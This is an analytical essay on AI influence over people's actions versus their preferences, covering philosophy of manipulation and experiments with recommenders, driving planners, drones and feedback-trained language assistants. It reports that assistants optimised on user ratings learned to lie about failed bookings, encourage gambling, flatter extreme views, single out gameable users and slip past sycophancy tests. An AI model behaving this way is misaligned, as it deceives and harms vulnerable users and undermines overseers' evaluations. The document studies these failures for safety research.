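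The philosopher L. A. Paul made the difficulty famous with *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned in any other way and also changes what she cares about most. Her main real example is having a child. She also imagines that all your friends have become vampires and tell you they would never go back. But they are judging by vampires' tastes, and you can't know what those are like until you share them. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for such decisions, because people might be happy with either choice. They think that comparing people's welfare might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives can be measured on a common scale.

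The problem with approval can arise from a change much smaller than becoming a parent, such as acquiring a taste for cookery videos. Fabian and Dold (2022) note in *Agentic preferences* that several critics have raised it against ordinary nudges, since a small change in how a choice is framed may also shape the preference that the person later reports.

One of Pettigrew's examples shows that being glad of a choice proves little, without further information, about whether it was a good one. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus that will clear within three months. If she conceives now, her child will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she would avoid by waiting. She will still love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait and have a different one. Her gladness would be sincere, but it seems a very poor reason not to wait.

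If Cheragh writes her novel, her literary standards will rise so far that the book no longer meets them, and she will wish she had not written it. Her regret would come from having become a better reader, so it is weak evidence that she should not have written the book. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. A system that aimed only to spare her regret could therefore not choose between the two.

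A case in Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) fits engagement-driven software even more closely. Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and he will give you an ample supply. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If a good life is one with a high total of fulfilled desires, and each daily dose counts for 5 points, you gain 1,825 points a year. Hardly anyone would accept the offer. Parfit therefore proposes counting only "global" preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole, and most people prefer a life without the addiction. His proposal works as long as the influence doesn't change the global preferences. But Bob, once converted, might well prefer the life in which he discovered the conspiracies.

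Pettigrew proposes that we stop looking for a single authoritative self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a short piece for a general audience, he treats a decision such as whether to become a parent as one made on behalf of a collective of past, present and future selves. The value of an outcome is then a weighted combination of the values that the selves in that outcome assign to it.

Applied to Bob over three steps, the method works like this. Only natural Bob exists if the feed does nothing, so that history keeps the 30 points he gives it. The history in which the feed always pushes gets −300 from him and +300 from influenced Bob. With a weight of $w$ on natural Bob, the pushing history is worth

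$$-300w + 300(1-w) = 300 - 600w$$

which is more than 30 whenever $w$ is below 0.45. Equal weights protect Bob, since the pushing history is then worth 0. Weighting each self by how long he lasts does not, because natural Bob lasts for only one step of the three, which makes the pushing history worth 100.

Weighting by duration is an especially bad rule for a feed, since the feed controls how long each Bob lasts and so could control how much weight each one gets. Pettigrew considers other rules, including one, drawn from his discussion of Parfit, that gives less weight to selves with weaker ties to the present one. He also spends a chapter on whether points can be compared between selves. In a later article, *Nudging for Changing Selves*, he applies the method to nudges, so the nudger has to consider the values people hold before the nudge as well as those it gives them. That is better than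 asking people only afterwards, but it leaves open whether a self that exists only because a company wanted more viewing time should have the same standing as any other. Weights alone can't settle that, because it depends on how the change came about.

### What a robber leaves intact

A robber who demands a woman's money or her life changes what she does without changing what she wants. Suppose she scores losing her purse at −100 and being shot at −10,000, and thinks there is a one in two chance that he will shoot if she refuses. Refusing has an expected score of −5,000, so she hands over the purse. The threat relies on her existing goals, and it would fail against someone who didn't mind dying.

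The commuter's first morning had the same structure. She braked because she preferred a short delay to the risk of a scrape. Her unchanged goals explain why she gave way, but they can't show that the car was entitled to make her do so.

Philosophers usually classify influences by how they affect a person's decision, not by whether they change her preferences. Persuasion offers reasons or incentives that she can weigh and reject. Coercion leaves her with no acceptable alternative, though she understands her position and makes the choice herself. Manipulation interferes with how she makes up her mind. Joseph Raz built a theory of freedom around such differences in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He holds that an autonomous person is part author of her own life, which requires the mental abilities to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's control. Coercion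 reduces her options, while manipulation leaves them unchanged but distorts how she reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. Raz's account of manipulation therefore covers both single decisions and lasting preferences, and he treats interference with either as an attack on the same independence.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. They emphasise secrecy because a person who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other fact. In one of their examples, someone loves martinis but worries about her weight and agrees that she shouldn't drink tonight. Her friends plant articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she stays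 sober. On this account, her friends manipulated her even though they served her goals and left them unchanged, because she acted on a plan of theirs she didn't know about.

Noam Scheiber reported in *The New York Times* in 2017 that when Uber's drivers tried to log off, the app could show them a message that they were only $10 short of some arbitrary total, such as $330. A driver who sees this message still wants to earn money and to go home. It gets him to drive for longer by using the well-documented tendency to fix on a target once someone has named one.

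Writers on manipulation disagree about much, but none of those cited here treats a change of preference as necessary for it. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that manipulators push a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals for them, such as truth in the case of beliefs. His examples include Satan openly tempting Christ with bread, and the story of B. F. Skinner's students, who supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. The students would have manipulated Skinner even if they changed only where he stood. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, questions the dominant view that manipulation has to bypass or subvert reason. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to Susser and his colleagues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully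 autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to demonstrate it empirically. The choice of definition also has legal consequences, since the European Union bans some manipulative AI systems.

One defense of nudging could also be used to defend feeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate. If she mentioned the 10% fatality rate instead, fewer patients might agree, although the two statements contain the same information and the patient wants to live in either case. Some writers conclude that choosing one frame over another is not manipulative, because the surgeon has to describe the odds somehow. A feed also has to show something. But this argument excuses only having an influence, not choosing that influence for one's own benefit. The surgeon would lose the excuse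 if she picked the 90% version because she earned a fee for each operation.

### A car that relies on fear

The 2016 planner predicts that a driver will brake because her reward function penalises closeness to another car. Without that penalty, she has no reason to make room. The merge therefore works through her fear of a collision, much as the robber's threat works through his victim's fear of being shot.

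The obvious reply is that drivers make one another yield all day. A driver who pulls out of a side road expects the traffic behind to slow down, and nobody calls that robbery. This reply is fairly strong. The rules are common knowledge, drivers who give way rely on others to do the same for them, and anyone who breaks the rules is answerable to the police or at least to other drivers. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) helps explain why this matters. He proposed that someone makes a threat when he would leave another person worse off than she would be in the normal and morally expected course of events. A robber does this. In traffic, the expected course of events includes other people entering the lane, and no driver has a right to an empty road, so a driver who loses a second to an ordinary merge is no worse off than she should expect to be.

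An ordinary merge also does not fit Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation, because the driver who brakes can see the merging car, and braking for it is sound judgement rather than a weakness.

However, the reply protects only merges that the shared rules would support. One way to test a merge is to ask whether the driver would still let the car in if she knew it would stop before hitting her. Where two lanes become one and cars take turns, she would, because it is the car's turn. When a car forces its way into a short gap to save a few seconds, she brakes only because she thinks it might not stop. The planner's prediction is equally accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone won't keep a car within the rules.

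Two other behaviours in the driving research are harder to defend by pointing to what human drivers do. When Sadigh and her co-authors rewarded the car for slowing the other driver down, they gave it a purpose that the rules of the road don't recognise and that the driver could not see. Another version of the planner makes the car edge towards a driver's lane to find out whether she is paying attention, which misleads her into reacting to a car that seems to be drifting. This second manoeuvre is closer to manipulation than the merge is, because it is covert and depends on a reflex. It may also be in her interest, because a car that detects she is distracted can keep its distance. In that respect it resembles the case of the friends with their articles about calories, and whether it wrongs her depends on whether good intentions can justify a small deception that she would probably accept if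 someone explained it.

### Teaching, therapy and a taste for jazz

Changing people's preferences is not wrong in itself, or ordinary schooling would be wrong. People acquire most of their values from parents, teachers, friends and books, and when they offer one another good arguments, they are trying to change what others think is worth wanting. Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor obstruct legitimate ones.

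For Ammann, a preference change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the person ends up valuing. Her examples all end with someone who loves jazz. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Since the outcome is the same, the difference in legitimacy must lie in the process, and Ammann proposes that it depends on how far a person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley has no particular view of jazz, but a recommender shows Finley many videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley did not set out to change, and the company's pursuit of revenue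 shaped what Finley saw, but nobody applied pressure like the cult's.

Requiring that people be able to correct course is sensible, but it leaves open whose corrections count. The nobleman deliberately took away his own ability to change direction, and many people would call his document legitimate for that reason. Children are also a difficult case, because they can't leave school and have few settled values to guide their own education. Ammann says her account still needs to be tested on parenting and education.

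Agreement at every step doesn't guarantee a legitimate result, either. In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and would remain very reluctant to murder, but he would mind the next pill slightly less. If every pill removes 1% of the reluctance he has left, seventy pills remove about half of it, and he will have agreed to each one. A feed's user is in a similar position if he chooses every video himself and each one makes the next a little more attractive, though each change is much smaller. So the person needs to be able to judge the whole change, preferably before it starts.

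Clients in therapy often choose to have their own preferences changed. Someone who is afraid of flying asks a therapist to help her lose the fear, and she can leave at any session. She is acting on a preference about what kind of person to be in order to change another preference. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything he does and would like to value it slightly less. His friend Gail has the balance about right, and he is sure that spending more time with her will move his preferences towards hers. A system that protected Giang's present preferences from all influence would frustrate something he wants now. It would also hold his values in place when he has good reason to change them, which Ammann warns against.

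### Four cases

The two arguments give different answers when whether a person's goals change and whether the influence is acceptable vary independently.

| | Acceptable | Wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals intact** | Two lanes become one. An automated car signals, takes its turn and merges, and the driver behind eases off for a second. | An automated car's planner has found that learner drivers brake early and hard, so it cuts in ahead of learners. |
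| **Goals changed** | Giang spends more time with Gail and comes to value seriousness a little less, as he hoped. | Bob's feed shows him conspiracy theories, which he objects to, until he wants them. |

The argument that preference change is worse applies only to influences that are otherwise alike, so it can't be used to compare Giang's friendship with the treatment of the learners. Without that condition, it would imply that the friendship is worse, which is absurd. The argument from how a decision comes about separates the acceptable influences from the objectionable ones in all four cases. The merging car takes its turn under a rule that everyone knows, while the planner singles out learners because they are easy to frighten. Giang chose his influence and can stop seeing Gail, but Bob never agreed to his.

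To test whether preference change makes things worse when everything else is equal, we have to keep the method fixed. Suppose an opera house secretly pays a video app to play arias over the scenes that move Tom most. In one version he buys a ticket, is bored and goes home unchanged. In another he acquires a lasting love of opera. The second version affects his life much more, but he seems better off in it. If a casino uses the same method, the lasting change is much worse, because Tom becomes a devoted gambler and loses money for years instead of on a single evening.

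So changing a person's preferences magnifies the effect of an influence, whether good or bad. This is a difference of degree, and it doesn't always count against changing preferences. We can't use Tom's own opinion to judge whether the influence was good or bad, because he will defend the opera and the casino with equal conviction. Anyone who thinks the gambling is worse is relying on a standard from outside Tom's present preferences, such as his earlier view, his bank balance or a general opinion about what makes a life go well.

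The argument from how a decision comes about also has a weakness, which a fifth case shows. A recommender that only predicts the next click may shift a user's tastes by accident. Nobody has targeted him, and he has lost no option that he knows of. Raz and Susser et al. describe coercion and manipulation as bending another person's will to a purpose, and here there may be no such purpose. Negligence seems a better word if the company could have measured the drift and did not. Brink (2008), answering a question from the public about whether it is immoral to influence people's desires, separates concern for people's welfare from respect for them as agents able to make their own decisions. A company can fail to show that respect through indifference as well as by design.

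### Telling the person what happened

One difference between the two kinds of influence remains, and it appears when someone tells the person the truth. Suppose an engineer explains to a learner driver that the car chose her because she was likely to panic. She wanted a calm drive then and still wants one, so the explanation gives her the only thing she lacked in order to complain. The same is true of the Uber driver and the surgeon's patient.

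Suppose instead that an engineer explains to Bob how his feed converted him. Bob may say he is grateful, and that it took a machine to show him what the newspapers were hiding. The explanation is complete, but it doesn't restore his objection, because the objection depended on preferences that the feed has changed.

People usually have more than one standard, though, and an influence seldom changes all of them. Tom may keep his season ticket and still be furious with the opera house, because most people dislike being tricked even when they like the result. So he can still object to the method after his new tastes have removed any objection to the result. How much this protects him depends on how deep the change went. A cult that teaches its members to be thankful for its techniques has also changed the standard by which they would have objected to those techniques.

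On this view, steering an action and changing a preference differ in kind, but only narrowly. Coercion and manipulation can both leave a person's goals unchanged, and that doesn't make either of them minor. Changing a preference adds one possible wrong, which is to remove the grounds on which the person would have objected to the outcome. To judge a steered action, it's often enough to give the person the facts afterwards and ask what they think. Judging a changed preference requires at least some other evidence, such as what the person said before the influence began.

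## Systems that learn to influence people in simulation and training

Bob's feed converted him because an invented table of scores rewarded it for doing so, and the opera house influenced Tom deliberately. We can't learn from either example whether an ordinary learning system would find an influence like that by itself when its designers reward it only for clicks, good ratings or blocked shots. Researchers have mostly studied this question with simulated people. They can look up a simulated person's preferences to see whether they have changed, and nobody is harmed if they have.

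### A recommender that moves its users' tastes

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues built a small simulated world and trained recommenders in it. Every item of content is a direction on a circle, and so are a user's tastes, $u$. An item $x$ is worth the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for an opposite. The user sees a list, $s$, and picks an item with probability

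$$\mathbb{P}(x \mid s, u) \propto \mathbb{P}(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

where $\mathbb{P}(s = x)$ is the share of the list that consists of such items, and $\beta$ sets how reliably he picks what he likes. Carroll and colleagues made $\beta$ depend on the user's tastes, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a much higher peak of 4 at 270°. By this rule, a user at 80° who sees an even mix of everything gets an average match of about 0.45 from each pick, while a user at 270° gets about 0.86. All the users start near 130°, so a recommender could collect more engagement by getting them to 270°.

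Tastes in this world move by a rule adapted from economics, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient. A user with tastes $u$ rates possible new tastes $u'$ by

$$V(u') = \mathbb{E}\big[\,0.9\,(x \cdot u) + 0.1\,(x \cdot u')\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the item he expects to pick next. He is more likely to adopt tastes with a higher $V$, and he expects the next list to resemble the commonest items in the present one. A feed can therefore move him by filling his list with one kind of item, because a taste for that kind becomes convenient. It is a mild version of Elster's sour grapes, written into the simulation.

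Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders by reinforcement learning. The short-horizon one counted only the engagement from the next pick, and the long-horizon one counted later engagement as well. Neither was rewarded for changing tastes. The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and gathered them in one region of the circle. The short-horizon recommender pushed them the same way, but much less.

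### Safe shifts and natural shifts

Whether this movement is bad depends on what one compares it with. Carroll and colleagues listed a few changes they were willing to trust, which they called safe shifts, and treated anything far from them as a reason to investigate, without trying to define a harmful change of taste. The crudest safe shift is no change at all, which keeps the user's starting tastes as the standard. But people's tastes change anyway, so the researchers added a second standard, the natural shift. Ideally, this is how a person's tastes would develop if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely among it. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers substituted a recommender that shows random items. It serves the same purpose as the inaction baseline in the dynamic-reward model. Even with random items, the simulated users' tastes drift, mostly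 towards 80°, on the other side from where the trained recommenders push them.

The measure scores the items users picked under a given recommender against three sets of tastes: those the users had when they picked, those they started with, and those they would have had if shown random items. Carroll and colleagues also trained versions of both recommenders with a penalty for moving users away from the last two, which they treated as safe standards.

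| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by starting tastes | Score by natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

By the total, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which did 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one. By the first column alone, the only one that resembles what a platform measures today, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender ranked first. Its users picked things they liked at the time, but those things had about zero value under the preferences they started with.

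Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommenders on the same total that they then used to grade them. The 16.05 therefore shows that an optimiser can hit this target while still earning engagement, but not that the target is the right one. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, although 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49. The total also counts every departure from the safe standards as a loss, so a user who had learned to love opera and was glad of it would count against the recommender just as Bob would.

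A company could not compute these scores directly, because it never sees its users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested whether software could learn to forecast those tastes from data a platform does have, such as which lists people saw and what they picked. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network predicts a user's next tastes and what someone with those tastes would pick, and training adjusts the taste predictions until the predicted picks match the real ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the network simulates a user's pick from the new list, adds it to the user's history and repeats, over many simulated futures.

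The forecasts were nearly as good as any that could be made with full knowledge of how the users worked, even when the assumed rule linking tastes to picks was somewhat wrong. They were less accurate about what a user's tastes would have been if he had started with a different recommender. They ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worse one, so a company relying on them would have chosen the right recommender but underestimated the harm the other would do. When Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised long-horizon recommender entirely on forecasts, its forecast total was 7.17 and its true total was 3.36.

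### Assistants trained on their users' approval

The recommender study built in a way for users' tastes to change and found that an optimiser used it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in assistants, using language models to play both sides of the conversation. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. A second model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, and these ratings were the only reward. Williams and colleagues treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They adjusted the assistant using these labels and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

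They used four kinds of conversation, each only one or two exchanges long:

| The user's situation | What the assistant learned to do | What it changed in the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| He wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit | Nothing that the simulation tracks, since he already wanted it |
| He wants to book a trip, but the booking tool has failed and he cannot see the error | Say that the booking worked, or talk him out of going | His belief about the booking, or his plan |
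| He is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks | What he does next |
| He asks a political question that reveals his own view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view | Nothing that the simulation tracks |

The assistant behaved well in almost all of these conversations before training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one example, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicine from her workplace to sell was more like a temporary loan. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, the third setting is the least realistic, because its simulated users had a good time if they took the harmful step and then rated the assistant more highly.

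No row of the table contains a change of preference. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming", and explain in an appendix that "feedback tampering" would suggest a deeper and more lasting effect, such as a change in the user's values. They concede that the mathematics could describe it either way. But their experiments are evidence that training on approval produces false beliefs, bad advice and flattery without changing what the user wants. The assistant that lies about a booking wrongs the user but leaves their goals unchanged, and the same was true of the Uber message and the cut-in on a learner driver.

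The more surprising result concerns who received the bad advice. In the gambling-and-drinking conversations, Williams and colleagues gave high ratings for encouragement to only some of the users, whom they called gameable. The rest preferred honest help. When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant still learned to pick them out and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. It could do so because each conversation came with notes about the user, and the notes on gameable users said that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. That looks like an obvious giveaway, so Williams and colleagues tried removing it, this time with gameable users making up half of the population:

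- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the assistant learned that people who liked red were gameable, and learned it faster than it had from the word "gullible".
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the assistant had to find out during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The 2016 driving planner does not target people in this way, although the version that tests drivers' attention comes close. A system can learn which people give way, and treat them differently, without a theory of why they do.

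### Attempts to train the behaviour out

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training, which had little effect even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked. But the tests had barely detected the problem even before this remedy. With 2% of users gameable, the trained assistant scored the same as the original.

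The other remedy was to have a separate language model filter out harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather. Users eventually discover a false booking when they get to the airport, but they may never discover that a manufactured doubt kept them at home.

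Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training. The effect of planning further ahead is much less certain. Bob's case suggests that systems become more dangerous when they do, and the results from the simulated recommenders supported this. But when Williams and colleagues extended the assistant's horizon to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase. They suspect their training method was too weak at long horizons, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested for assistants.

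Later papers have found related problems with other sources of feedback. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report that misaligned behaviour emerges when language models compete for audiences. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a few users can use malicious ratings to teach a model falsehoods, which it then repeats to others. This also matters for targeting, because if one kind of user's ratings can shape how a model treats similar users, the people harmed need not be the ones who gave the ratings. According to the same paper, many developers now repeatedly retrain their models on new user feedback, so a loop like the one Williams and colleagues simulated exists in practice.

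### Robots that shift a partner's strategy

Robotics researchers have produced influence more deliberately, with systems that take into account how their behaviour in one encounter affects their partner in later ones. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, built a robot that meets the same partner repeatedly. The partner's strategy stays fixed during an encounter but may change before the next one, depending on what the robot did. The robot never sees this strategy, so it has to estimate it. One neural network compresses the last encounter into eight numbers, and another is trained to reconstruct the next encounter from them. Those numbers serve as the robot's estimate of its partner's next strategy. The robot then learns, by trial and error, to maximise its total reward over many encounters. Xie and colleagues stress that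 influence arises "without any explicit reward or encouragement".

The clearest demonstration used an air-hockey table with two robot arms. A striker shot the puck left, right or down the middle, and always avoided the place where the robot had last blocked. The robot earned a bonus for blocking on the left. After training, it blocked 91% of shots, against 44% for a standard learning method that ignored the striker's strategy. It also got the striker to shoot left 41% of the time, when the maximum was about half because the striker never shot to the same place twice in a row. A version of the robot trained to optimize only for the current shot also blocked well, but the striker's shots stayed evenly spread. The robot that took later shots into account had learned to choose its blocks so that the next shot would more often go left.

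Xie and colleagues also ran a driving simulation in which the robot had to overtake a car that kept moving into whichever lane the robot had last used. The far-sighted robot did no better than the short-sighted one, because all of the other driver's strategies were equally good for the robot and it had nothing to gain by preferring one. Influence appeared when the partner's strategy affected the robot's reward and the robot planned far enough ahead to benefit, the same conditions as in Bob's table.

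He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, apply the idea to an automated car at a crossroads. The first vehicle to reach a line just before the junction has the right of way. The simulated human driver is either a leader, who intends to go first, or a follower, who intends to yield. She estimates which role the automated car is playing from its movements, and may switch to the opposite one. When the car compares possible movements, it also predicts how each would change her estimate, and therefore her role, over the next five seconds.

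He and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times. When the car played a fixed role and the driver started as a leader, she crossed first every time. When the car planned for her change of mind, it crossed first in 87.8% of runs, and there were no collisions. This still worked in 78.1% of runs when the car assumed that she would always switch but she did so only 30% of the time. It never worked when the car put her chance of switching at 95% and the true figure was 100%. The planner discards any movement with more than a 2% predicted chance of bringing the vehicles too close, so a 5% chance that she would hold her course ruled out the attempt.

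He and his colleagues call this persuasion, but in the sense used in the previous section it is closer to bluffing, because the car gives her no reason to yield except that it seems to be going ahead. The car changes her intention, which lies somewhere between a single action and a strategy, but not her reward formula, which favours progress and penalises collisions and hard manoeuvres.

The claim that driving planners influence only actions is therefore too broad. It fits the 2016 planner, but the car at the crossroads plans for a change in what the driver intends, and the air-hockey robot influences a strategy that outlasts the encounter. None of these systems is built to change what a driver wants, but the air-hockey robot's method does not prevent it. The robot's eight numbers have no labels, so if a commuter came to enjoy blocking automated cars, and her enjoyment affected the robot's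 reward, the numbers could encode her new preference and the robot could encourage or discourage it.

### What a simulated person leaves out

All these simulated people change only in the ways their designers allowed. The air-hockey striker is programmed to avoid the last block. The driver at the crossroads switches roles with a probability that He and colleagues chose. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), an automated car slows down in front of a fast driver to make him move to the inner lane. The simulation assumes that his driving style never changes, so he would not come to resent automated cars however long it ran.

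The recommender study has the opposite bias. Its users' tastes can move, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose settings in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to move them. They add that this will not be true of every real platform. If users had been equally easy to serve at 80° and 270°, the recommender would have had much less reason to move anyone. The result shows that an ordinary optimiser will exploit a difference in how easy users are to serve, if there is one. The simulation assumes the size of that difference and how readily tastes move, so it does not measure either in real users.

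Williams and colleagues partly answer this objection. They claim only that some people reward bad advice, and their assistant identified such users even when they were one in fifty. It therefore matters less whether the typical simulated user is realistic. Their answer still assumes that real people who reward bad advice would rate replies as the simulated ones did, consistently enough for training to pick up the pattern. They ran no experiment with real users, partly because of the ethics of giving such advice to vulnerable people.

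Better simulators may not settle the matter. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains language models to write messages that pass for a real user's, but does not establish whether the reasoning behind the messages resembles a person's. Influence depends on that reasoning, because a simulated user could sound entirely human and still be much easier or harder to persuade than a real one. Studies such as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead measure changes in human participants' beliefs and behaviour, but they have no access to what those participants really want.

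The air-hockey robot is a small example of how a strategy that works against a robot can fail against a person. Xie and colleagues had planned to test it against more than ten people, but the pandemic closed their laboratory for months. In a pilot, they found that the far-sighted version, which had learned to influence its opponent, blocked with the edges of its paddle. This worked well enough against a robot striker but failed when a person's shots were less exact. They tested the short-sighted version against an expert instead, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots. The far-sighted version never played a recorded game against a person.

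## Experiments with drivers who meet the same robot again and again

Researchers have also tested repeated influence by having people meet an automated vehicle dozens of times in one sitting, mostly in simulators and online games. The results are relevant to the 2016 driving planner, which assumes that a driver who brakes and then drives on will respond the same way next time.

### A test of single encounters

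Sadigh and her co-authors tested the 2016 planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator. Each driver met the automated car in several scenes, with and without a term in its reward function for affecting the driver. The researchers measured what that term was meant to change, such as the driver's speed on the highway or whether she crossed the junction first. Drivers mostly responded as the planner predicted.

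The same ten people drove with and without the extra term, so this is a fair test of whether the planner can steer an action, though the sample is small. It does not show how they would act in later encounters, because a driver who braked and then resolved never to give way to that car again would have recorded the same speed as one who braked and forgot about it.

### Drivers who stop giving way

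Sagheb and colleagues tested a planner of the same type on people who each met it 36 times. The planner was rewarded more the slower the person drove and penalized for collisions. It predicted her response with a formula that gave her points for speed and subtracted 100 for a crash. Participants saw a score on their screens that worked the same way, so the planner's formula for what they were trying to achieve was as accurate as any planner's is likely to be.

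Forty-five people took part online. They watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove a simulated car with a wheel and pedals. Everyone met the automated car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Because people might improve simply by getting used to the simulator, the researchers first had the ten drivers practise without automated cars until they consistently reached expert scores.

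The online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first (p < .001). This change appeared on the highway and at the intersection. There was no significant change at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. In all three settings, the ten drivers got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first. Some had learned to anticipate the car and steer round it.

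The drivers wanted the same points at the end as at the beginning, so the car's formula for what they wanted was still right. The car lost its influence because they had found a better way to earn those points. It took them only a dozen meetings in each setting to go from braking to blocking, as the invented commuter does, though their preferences did not change as hers eventually do.

### A planner that expects people to adapt

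Sagheb and colleagues' model of long-term influence includes a rule for how a person's strategy changes. They compared a planner built on this model with the standard planner and with a version of the standard planner that added random variation to its movements, since people might find it harder to work around a car that never did quite the same thing twice. Twenty people each drove 180 trials, with 30 on a highway and 30 at an intersection for each planner.

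All three planners slowed people down at first. By the end, participants had found ways round the standard planner and the noisy one, while the planner that modelled their adaptation was still crossing the intersection ahead of them. Over the whole experiment, participants made less progress with this planner than with either of the others in both settings (p < .001). It had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy planner (p = .87).

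After driving against each planner, participants rated two statements from 1 to 7. They found the adaptive planner harder to predict than the other two and agreed more strongly that they had changed their driving because of it.

The tests of progress and collisions treat the 600 encounters per planner as if each came from a different person, although only 20 people took part, so their very small p-values overstate how certain the results are. The tests on the ratings count each person once and are still significant, at p < .01 for predictability and p < .05 for change.

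Sagheb and colleagues tried the idea on foot as well. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person met a standard drone 25 times and a modified one 25 times. The standard drone always backed off when a person came within a fixed distance. The modified drone maximised a different total:

$$R_R = \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\phi^{t+1}) + \sum_{s} r_R(s)$$

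The sum is the ordinary reward for crossing quickly without a collision. In this version, $\phi$ is the person's estimate of what the drone is trying to achieve, and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. If she thinks the drone is equally likely to be cautious or pushy, the entropy is 1 bit, and if she is 90% sure it is cautious, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. The designers choose the weight $\lambda$, and a positive value rewards the drone for keeping her uncertain. In practice, the drone switched at random between backing off early and backing off late.

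The study measured influence by how long the drone spent reversing, which it did when a person insisted on going first. The modified drone reversed significantly less (p < .001), although here too the test counted repeated crossings by the same 11 people as separate observations.

The evidence that walkers learned to exploit the standard drone is much weaker. The drone reversed for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (t(10) = −1.45, reported p = .09). That p-value fits a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about .18. So the study supports the claim that walkers give way more often to an unpredictable drone, but offers little evidence that a predictable one loses its influence as people learn.

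In both experiments, the robot that kept its influence was harder to anticipate. The drone was designed to be unpredictable, while the car's unpredictability seems to have come from planning against a model of people who adapt. Random variation alone did not help the noisy planner. But Sagheb and colleagues did not test a planner that modelled adaptation and was also easy to predict, so they cannot separate the effect of modelling the driver's adaptation from the effect of being hard to predict.

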